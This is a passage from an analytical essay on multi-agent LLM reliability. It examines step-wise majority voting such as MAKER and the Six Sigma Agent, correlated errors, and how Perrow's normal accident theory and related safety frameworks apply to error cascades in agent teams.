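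MAKER uses separate model calls for each move. Meyerson and colleagues describe each call as an agent, but it makes one decision and stops, so the system is closer to a pipeline with a million stages. The prompt contains the rules, the previous move, the current position and a short procedure. If the previous move didn't involve the smallest disk, the model moves that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. The model returns its move and the resulting position, and both go into the next prompt. The prompt omits the earlier history, so a long record can't confuse the model.

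A program discards any reply that is longer than 750 tokens or has the wrong format, then requests another. It also requires the new position to contain each of the 20 disks exactly once. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones.

### A race to a lead of *k*

For each move, MAKER collects replies until one answer has *k* more votes than any other. Suppose the replies are independent, each is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong ones agree. Having all the wrong replies agree is the worst case, because a wrong answer is less likely to win when the wrong votes are split.

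With *k* = 2, the votes might arrive in the order right, wrong, right, right. The probability of this sequence is *p*³(1 − *p*). If we swap every vote, the wrong answer wins, with probability (1 − *p*)³*p*. The first sequence is (*p* / (1 − *p*))² times as likely as the second. The winner of any race has exactly *k* more votes than the loser, so swapping the votes always gives a ratio of (*p* / (1 − *p*))^*k*. The right answer therefore wins with probability

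1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*) / *p*)^*k*)

Raising this to the power of 1,048,575 gives the chance of a perfect run. The table assumes each attempt is right 99% of the time.

| Lead required | Chance that a step goes wrong | Chance of a perfect run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | Practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | Practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

Raising *k* by 1 makes errors about 99 times rarer, so the task can be about 99 times as long with the same chance of success. A lead of 5 would be enough for about 100 million steps. The expected number of errors over *s* steps is about *s* × ((1 − *p*) / *p*)^*k*, so *k* only has to grow in proportion to the logarithm of *s* to keep this number constant. The extra work is small, since a lead of 4 takes about 4.1 votes per move on average.

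The method depends on dividing the task into small steps, because a reply that covered 1,000 moves would almost never be entirely correct. By Meyerson and colleagues' cost formula, completing the task with such replies would cost about 23,000 times as much as with single-move replies at the same *k*.

### The perfect run

To choose a model, Meyerson and colleagues tested several on a sample of single moves. The reasoning model o3-mini had the lowest error rate of the commercial models, but gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without extended reasoning, had the lowest projected cost. The open model gpt-oss-20B would have cost even less, but its hosting service was less reliable.

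The target was a 95% chance of a perfect run, which required a lead of 3 votes with gpt-4.1-mini. *Cracking the Million-Step Problem with Multi-Agent AI System*, a blog post by kenhuangus, gives the projected cost as about $3,500 but names the wrong model.

MAKER got all 1,048,575 moves right. This was a single run, and a method with only a 34% chance of a perfect run could easily have done the same. The votes are better evidence that the method worked as intended. After the third round, the number of undecided moves fell exponentially, as the theory predicts. In two trials on the same 10,000 randomly chosen moves, no move was wrong both times.

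However, errors weren't fully independent. In the full run, the first two votes were both wrong on more moves than independence would predict, and the strict format check removed only some of these cases.

Move 10,241 needed 18 votes. In the wrong replies that Meyerson and colleagues published, the model treated the bottom disk on a peg as the top one and tried to place disk 13 on it. These replies gave the same move but two different resulting positions, so they counted as separate answers in the vote. Both positions were illegal, but they passed the format check, which covers the number of disks and not their order.

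### Steps where the model is usually wrong

Voting makes matters worse if the model usually gives the same wrong answer. The table applies the formula to a single step.

| Chance that one attempt is right | Lead of 1 | Lead of 3 | Lead of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 77% | 98% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 40% | 23% | 2% |

If one move in the million had a 40% success rate and all the others 99%, the chance of a perfect run with a lead of 4 would fall from 99% to 16%. A larger lead would reduce that chance further. When there are more than two possible answers, the right one only needs to be the most common. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that if a wrong answer is more likely than the right one, the right answer's chance of winning a majority vote falls to zero as the number of votes grows.

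*DIANOIA* (2026) found this effect in competition mathematics, where voting on five complete answers lowered accuracy from 70.0% to 56.7%. The model was usually wrong on many of the problems, so the majority answer was often wrong too.

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) looked for such steps in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which equal numbers of red and blue checkers swap sides on a one-dimensional board. As in MAKER, each model call received the strategy and the current position and proposed one move, and a move needed a lead of 3 votes to be chosen. The table shows how often o4-mini solved the whole puzzle.

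| Checkers of each colour | Moves | Voting | Voting with lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 168 | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 76% |

The voting rule that had worked for a million moves failed on a puzzle of fewer than 200. o4-mini was almost always right on most moves, but with 12 or more checkers of each colour, it was wrong more than half the time on a few moves. Length alone doesn't explain the failures, because GPT-5.2 with voting solved the puzzle every time with 14 checkers of each colour, never with 15, and 96% of the time with 16.

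Pushkin and Abbé's remedy is lookahead. When the first votes disagree, the model predicts eight moves ahead from both the current position and the previous one, and the system takes its votes on the disputed move from these predictions. Predicting further ahead often reveals the mistake. On o4-mini, lookahead used about four to five times as many tokens as ordinary voting. It also can't help when the first votes all agree on a wrong answer, because the system accepts that answer immediately.

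Most errors on the hardest moves came from copying. The model dropped or added a checker in a long row of identical ones, so the board it passed on was too short or too long. Pushkin and Abbé left MAKER's format check out of their comparison and doubted that it would catch systematic errors. But a check that counted the checkers, as MAKER's counts the disks, would have rejected these boards before the vote. If most of the wrong replies were malformed like this, the right answer would probably have won the vote among the remaining replies, though it would have taken more attempts. The experiment is strong evidence against voting alone, but weaker evidence against MAKER as a whole.

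### A plan that every voter shares

Voting can't correct an error in the procedure itself, because all the agents share it. The procedure in MAKER's prompt moves the stack to the third peg only if the number of disks is even. With 21 disks, it would move the whole stack to the middle peg. The puzzle would end in the wrong position even if every call followed its instructions perfectly and every vote was unanimous.

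A short program can solve the Hanoi puzzle, which is the most obvious objection to the result. Meyerson and colleagues reply that they used the puzzle to test whether models can carry out long tasks, not to find its solution. This is reasonable for an experiment, but it limits the practical lesson. When a task has a complete procedure and an exact record of its state, ordinary code can often do it more cheaply, as the loan team's calculator does. Voting suits the gatherer's work better, because reading a scanned table is hard to program but has one right answer that repeated readings can match.

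Cognizant describes the achievement as executing "a known plan" and says the next step is idea generation and planning. A second objection is that requiring zero errors is too strict, because many real tasks can tolerate a few. Meyerson and colleagues answer that some safety-critical systems can't tolerate any.

### 3.4 defects per million

*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) applies voting to business tasks such as checking invoices, routing support tickets and analysing contracts. A planner divides each task into small actions, and a mix of inexpensive models makes five attempts at each action. A program groups answers with similar meanings, and a language model picks the best one from the largest group. If that group has less than 60% of the answers, the system adds attempts, up to 13 in total.

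The system takes its name from a manufacturing standard of at most 3.4 defects per million opportunities. Patel and colleagues report that it meets this standard, with 14,700 times fewer errors than a single GPT-4o-mini agent. However, they state in their appendix that the defect rates follow from the binomial formula, which gives the chance that most attempts are wrong if each has a 5% error rate and the errors are independent. They don't report how many actions they tested, and measuring such a low rate directly would take millions of actions. For 13 attempts, the formula gives about 1.0 defects per million, not 3.4.

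Patel and colleagues report observing contested votes on 8% to 14% of actions, depending on the task. They also observed a correlation between errors of 0.42 at first, 0.18 with more randomness in the outputs, and about 0.08 with models from different families.

Even a correlation of 0.08 undermines the headline result. To allow for correlation, Patel and colleagues assume that the attempts all succeed or fail together in that share of cases and are independent in the rest. For 13 attempts, this gives an upper limit of

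0.92 × 0.000001 + 0.08 × 0.05 ≈ 0.004

That is about 4,000 errors per million, roughly one-twelfth the rate for a single attempt. According to the paper, the system could tolerate a correlation of about 0.99. But rearranging its formula shows that 13 attempts are guaranteed to meet the standard only if the correlation is below about 0.00005.

Using different models may not reduce the correlation to 0.08 on other tasks. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, it averaged 0.56 among the most accurate models from several companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

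Giving voters different instructions may not help either. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) tested giving each voter its own reasoning strategy for competition mathematics and concluded that it doesn't work.

### Voting without a known procedure

Meyerson and colleagues made a first attempt to have the agents find the steps themselves, using multiplication of large numbers. Some agents proposed ways to split a problem into two simpler ones, others voted on the proposals, and the process repeated until the parts were small enough to solve. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. This goes further than Hanoi because the agents had to choose how to split the problem. But unlike most office work, multiplication has exact intermediate results and one right answer.

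*Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) tested voting on web browsing, which is a harder task. At each step, an agent generated several possible next actions and carried out the most common one. On one benchmark, going from 10 candidates to 20 made almost no difference. On another, with tasks on live websites, the success rate fell from 22.6% with one candidate to 15.1% with 20, probably because the agent described the same action in different words, which split that action's votes and let another action win.

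Grouping answers by meaning, as the Six Sigma Agent does, could reduce this problem but could also create another. "Liabilities are 400 million" and "liabilities are 440 million" are similar sentences, and if the program put them in the same group, the vote would hide the disagreement.

*Disagree to Explore, Agree to Commit* (2026) uses agreement more selectively in an agent that repairs software. The agent generates 16 candidate actions at each step. While exploring the code, it favours actions that differ from its recent ones. Once at least two candidates would change a file, it favours a change with broad support among them. This makes sense because there can be several good places to look next, so the most popular search isn't necessarily the most useful, but a wrong change to a file can cause errors in every later step.

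## What the cases share, seen through normal accident theory

Votes and gates make single handoffs more reliable. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that in some systems, making parts more reliable can't prevent every accident, because small failures combine in ways no designer foresaw. He compared nuclear plants, chemical works and ships by their complexity and coupling. These two properties also help explain why an error spreads through some agent teams but not others.

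### Complexity and coupling

Perrow distinguishes component failure accidents from system accidents. In a component failure accident, one part fails and the effects follow a path that the designers could anticipate, as when a burst pipe floods the room below. In a system accident, which he also calls a *normal* accident, several failures interact in a way that nobody anticipated. Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents*, a summary of Perrow's book, explains that "normal" means the accidents result from the system's own characteristics, not that they are frequent.

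*Interactive complexity* is the extent to which parts affect each other through unfamiliar, unplanned or invisible sequences. An assembly line can have hundreds of stations and still be simple, because workers can see which one has stopped and what depends on it. *Tight coupling* is a lack of slack, so that a change in one part reaches the next before anyone can intervene. AHRQ, the US government's healthcare research agency, describes a tightly coupled process as one that has to finish within a certain period once it has started.

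In Perrow's scheme, a dam is tightly coupled but simple, a university is complex but loosely coupled, and a nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. He argues that a system with both properties will eventually have an accident, however good its parts are. Better parts make failures rarer but don't rule out unforeseen combinations of failures. Safety devices can add new combinations, since each is another part that can interact with the rest.

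### Small failures at Three Mile Island

Perrow's main example is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps that sent water to the steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but someone had left the valves on their pipes closed, so no water got through. Pressure in the reactor rose until a relief valve opened, then stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed.

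Cooling water escaped through the open valve for more than two hours. One instrument seemed to show that the reactor had too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted. The plant had a backup or an indicator for each of the small failures, but not for all of them together. Perrow rejects "operator error" as the explanation because the operators' decision made sense given what their instruments showed.

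The loan team could have a small accident of the same kind. Suppose a gate checks the gatherer's figures against the accounts, and both use a backup copy when the main archive is down. If the backup still holds last year's accounts, the gatherer will copy last year's figures, and the gate will pass them because they match. If the borrower has gone over its limit since then, the bank won't find out. A better model wouldn't help, because the gatherer read its file correctly.

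In *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (2023), Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy apply Perrow's framework to AI. They summarize him as arguing that major accidents are nearly unavoidable if the systems he describes run for long enough. That may not take long for agents. If an unforeseen combination of failures spoils one loan review in 10,000, a bank that runs 1,000 reviews a day can expect one spoiled review about every ten days.

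### The ten cases on two dimensions

The table places each case by its section heading. Like Perrow's own chart of industries, it relies on judgement.

| Case | Interactions | Coupling | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying failures in 1,642 recorded runs | Mixed | Mixed | The frameworks range from fixed sequences to supervised teams. |
| A correct message passed down a chain of models | Simple | Tight | Each model reads only the last version, so a lost fact can't return. |
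| A false fact at the first stage of a pipeline | Simple | Tight | Only the first agent reads the filings. |
| One unreliable agent in teams of different shapes | Simple in chains, more complex elsewhere | Looser with a second route | Another answer can replace the faulty one. |
| One false claim planted in six agent frameworks | Complex in meshes | Tight | An agent that ignores a claim can receive it again from others. |
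| Five team designs compared on equal budgets | Depends on the design | Loose in financial research, tight in PlanCraft | Searches can run separately, but crafting steps can't. |
| A corrupted entry in shared memory or a working file | Complex | Loose until an agent acts on the entry | Agents that never exchange messages affect each other. |
| When a subagent returns nothing, or only part of the answer | Complex | Loose while a retry is possible | The orchestrator can't see why a result is missing. |
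| Checks and typed contracts between stages | Slightly more complex | Looser | A gate allows time for repair but adds retries and false rejections. |
| Voting on every step of a million-step task | Simple | Loose until the vote ends | Extra attempts can outvote an error, but each later move depends on the winner. |

A one-way chain is easy to understand but hard to interrupt. In shared memory, a bad entry may sit unused for weeks, which can leave time to catch it, but nobody knows which agents will read it. Voting reduces both complexity and coupling, but only by limiting the system to tasks with a known procedure and one right answer per step.

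These placements also depend on how tight coupling is defined. A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, so its operators can't stop everything and investigate. Most agent pipelines can wait a day between stages, and a program can save their state and rerun them. They are tightly coupled mainly because a developer chose to pass each output on immediately or gave later stages no other source. AHRQ's definition requires the process itself to be time-dependent, so most of the chains in the table would count as loosely coupled under it.

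Perrow's pessimism is less convincing for a system that only drafts reports than for one whose agents send letters, place orders or shut down networks, because those actions are hard to reverse. Staged commits and isolation are useful partly because they keep a system's work reversible for longer.

### Testing faults in pairs

Most of the experiments planted one fault and followed it along a known route. Under Perrow's definition, the resulting failures are component failure accidents, even if every agent in the team adopted the error.

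The Magentic-One runs described at the start come closer to a system accident, because a content filter and the program that ran the agents together produced the unsupported answers. Some of Wang, Wen and colleagues' runs had a second, independent fault, but these would count as system accidents only if the two faults interacted unexpectedly.

Fault injection could test for such interactions directly. Let *L*(A) be the loss in task success from fault A alone, *L*(B) the loss from fault B alone, and *L*(A, B) the loss from both together. The extra loss from the combination is

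*L*(A, B) − *L*(A) − *L*(B)

In the bank's accident, the whole loss comes from the combination of an unavailable archive and an old backup. Either fault alone does no harm, so testing for each separately would find nothing wrong.

The number of tests grows quickly when faults are combined. The fifteen kinds of fault in *MAS-FIRE* make 105 pairs and 455 groups of three, before counting the places where each fault could occur. Jia and colleagues' blind-trust test did combine two problems, a bad instruction and planted errors. But testing known faults in pairs can't cover a dependency that nobody has listed, such as the shared backup file.

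Developers can accept Perrow's argument and still work to improve individual agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats the reliability of single agents as central to how often errors cascade. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) argues nearly the opposite, that resilience depends on topology rather than individual accuracy. It cites a medical study in which teams with a shared pool of information were the most vulnerable to cascades, while decentralized teams absorbed local errors.

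The earlier cases support part of each view. A stronger model reduced failures in the MAST data, but in Zhou and colleagues' tests of damaged messages, adding a link helped more than changing the model. Perrow's claim is about the accidents that remain when the parts are good, and an agent that fails on half its tasks still has many ordinary failures to fix.

### Who should decide when something goes wrong

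Perrow also argues that complexity and tight coupling require opposite kinds of management. In a complex system, the people closest to a problem need freedom to investigate and improvise, because a distant manager can't understand it in time. In a tightly coupled system, everyone has to respond immediately and in the same way, which requires central control. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of military software accidents, also associates tight coupling with centralization. A system with both properties needs both kinds of management, and Perrow doubts that an organization can provide both.

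An orchestrator faces a similar conflict. It can stop the whole team or keep a disputed figure out of the final report, but it often lacks information that a subagent has, such as the fact that a page was blocked. Central control also makes errors at the centre more dangerous. In both of Xie and colleagues' star teams, a false claim in the hub's instructions reached every agent.

The conflict is less severe if the system divides decisions by type. Subagents can choose their own sources and retry failed searches, because bad choices of this kind are easy to reverse. A central program can control the shared budget, the final verdict and any outside action. This doesn't resolve every case, because a subagent may still fail to report the one detail that should have stopped the letter.

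### Organizations that rarely fail

The best-known challenge to Perrow comes from studies of organizations that use dangerous technology but have very few accidents. In the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and colleagues at Berkeley observed air traffic control, a nuclear power plant and the US Navy's aircraft carriers. Crews on a carrier launch and land aircraft within seconds of each other on a crowded deck, so the work seems both complex and tightly coupled.

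These *high reliability organizations* train constantly, use overlapping checks and treat small errors as warnings. They also change who is in charge. An aircraft carrier has a strict hierarchy in routine work, but the most junior sailor on deck can halt flight operations after noticing a danger. The psychologist Karl Weick explained that people who share the same assumptions and training can decide separately and still act consistently. The strongest argument against Perrow is therefore practical. It may not matter much that an accident is theoretically inevitable if an organization can run a risky system for decades without a disaster.

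Agent teams can copy some of this. Every agent could have the authority to stop an outside action, and a common contract could give them the same understanding of the task. The alertness of a good deck crew is harder to copy, because agents in Wang, Wen and colleagues' failed runs rarely acted on evidence of an error. Shared assumptions are also riskier when every agent runs on the same model, because the agents share its blind spots.

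Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of US nuclear weapons. He found a series of close calls that fitted Perrow's theory better, even though the military's money, discipline and strong reasons to avoid an accident should have made it a good case for the high reliability theorists. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Duluth mistook a bear climbing a fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the warning into an order for nuclear-armed interceptors to take off. An officer stopped them on the runway.

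However, Perrow's supporters and critics can both cite Sagan's close calls as evidence. The cases involved the unexpected interactions that his supporters emphasize, but people stopped them before any led to a nuclear war.

Sagan also examined how organizations' interests affect safety. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) places his work and Perrow's in the same tradition and applies that tradition to AI. The *normalization of deviance*, a concept from a study of the Challenger space shuttle disaster, occurs when people gradually come to accept an unsafe practice because nothing has gone wrong yet. Bad checks could encourage this. The airline's baggage gate was wrong almost every time it rejected a change, so staff would have good reason to start overriding its rejections, including the correct ones.

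### Accidents in which every part works

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, objects that accidents don't require any part to fail. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she treats safety as a problem of control, where accidents happen when a system doesn't enforce the limits that keep it out of a dangerous state. In one of her examples, the Mars Polar Lander, the legs and the software both did what their designers had specified, but the software probably treated the jolt of the unfolding legs as a landing and shut down the engines while the craft was still above the surface.

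The case of the two agents that saved the same loan file fits Leveson's account better than Perrow's. Each agent corrected a real error, and the file system saved what it received, but the calculator still reported the wrong ratio. A search for a faulty component would find nothing, but an engineer using Leveson's approach would look for a missing control, which here was a version check.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies this approach to AI. It describes a *hazard* as a system state that comes before a loss and that engineers can either design out or help the system recover from. At the bank, one hazard is a ready-to-send letter that relies on an outdated ratio. The paper also argues that many approaches to AI confuse safety with better performance. A more accurate calculator would not have prevented the bank's error, because it would still have read the wrong version of the file.

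Perrow's main advice to engineers is to loosen the system, simplify it or not build it. Leveson's approach gives them more to do, but they still have to foresee a hazard before they can control it. It is also easy to conclude after any accident that some control was inadequate.

Another objection is that complexity and coupling are hard to measure. Perrow acknowledged that he placed industries on his chart by judgement. This makes the theory hard to disprove, because an accident seems to confirm it and a long safe period may only mean the accident hasn't happened yet. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins questioned whether Three Mile Island was a normal accident. A relief valve had stuck open at a similar plant in Ohio in 1977, and operators there had also cut back the emergency water. Better communication between the companies and regulators might have prevented the accident at Three Mile Island.

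Researchers can measure coupling more easily in agents than in power plants because they can run the same task many times, as Yu and colleagues did for REPA. Complexity is still hard to measure because a diagram of a team of agents shows only the links its designers know about.

### Guidance on cascades and shared models

The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organization, covers both spreading errors and shared blind spots in its guidance for companies. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) considers teams of agents all controlled by one organization. It describes a *cascading reliability failure* as an unexpected error by one agent that others accept and build on. It attributes such errors partly to models' "spiky" abilities, meaning that a model may do expert work and then fail at something that seems easier.

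In one invented example, a forecasting agent at a manufacturer reads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K". A second agent orders materials for 105,000 units, a third reorganizes the factory, and a fourth reserves trucks and warehouses. By the time managers notice, the company has committed millions. In Perrow's terms, this is a component failure in a simple, tightly coupled chain. A program that compared the order with past sales would probably catch the error.

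Agents with access to earlier answers or other evidence sometimes corrected errors in the cases above, so Reid and colleagues are too general when they write that agents typically accept another agent's bad input uncritically. They also propose a useful test, which is to plant the 105K error in a simulation, add up the cost of the resulting orders, overtime and transport, and time how long a manager takes to trace the error to the chart. Unlike a count of the agents that adopted the error, this would show how much damage the company couldn't easily undo.

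Reid and colleagues treat *monoculture collapse*, in which agents built on the same or similar models fail on the same inputs, as a separate problem. In their example, a team of five fraud-detection agents are all variants of one model. Criminals find wording that the model misclassifies, and all five agents approve the transactions. The team reports high confidence because its members agree. No error has to pass between the agents, so cutting the links between them wouldn't help. Using different models might help, but Reid and colleagues note that different models often have similar designs and training data.

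*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) uses the term "strong coupling" both for agents that are too closely connected and for agents that are too similar. It is better for designers to treat these as separate problems, because a delay or a gate can loosen the connection between two agents but can't make them less alike.

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, includes cascading failures in its top ten for agentic applications. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides by the list's co-lead, defines them as the spread of a single fault or malicious event across linked agents, whose automatic actions increase the harm. In the slides' example, a security agent mistakes normal network traffic for an attack. Other agents trust the alert and isolate parts of the network, which causes an outage.

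This definition is narrower than the one used here because it requires the harm to grow. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which sorts incidents by OWASP's categories, requires only that a fault spread beyond its origin across agents, sessions, workflows or a fleet. A wrong figure that three agents copy unchanged would meet the registry's requirement but might not meet OWASP's.

The recommended controls mostly loosen the coupling. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), OWASP's measures include a fixed limit on how much of a system one failure can affect and an automatic policy check before every sensitive tool call. In the false-alert example, such a limit could let the agents isolate one server but require a person's approval to isolate the whole network.

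### What an account of a real failure would need

None of the ten cases is a post-mortem of a failure in production, so the table can't show how often deployed teams have system accidents. OWASP's announcement of its list, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), gives a real incident or exploit for six of the ten risks, but not for cascading failures. The registry has 451 incidents within OWASP's scope, but its creators warn that the categories don't estimate real-world risk.

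Recent writing that applies Perrow to AI is also fairly general. DomainTools' *Cybersecurity Reading List* (2026), a company newsletter, argues that agentic systems are complex because they stack several layers of models, but it doesn't trace a failure through those layers. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) is more careful. It uses Perrow to discuss organizational failure and adds that applying his theory to a particular deployment requires describing the interactions involved.

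For a team of agents, such a description would have to include the messages as well as which version of each file every component read, which services the components shared, what the checks compared, and when each action became irreversible. In the bank's accident, the gatherer's messages and the gate's approval would both look correct. Only a record of the files that the gatherer and the gate opened would show that both had used last year's accounts.
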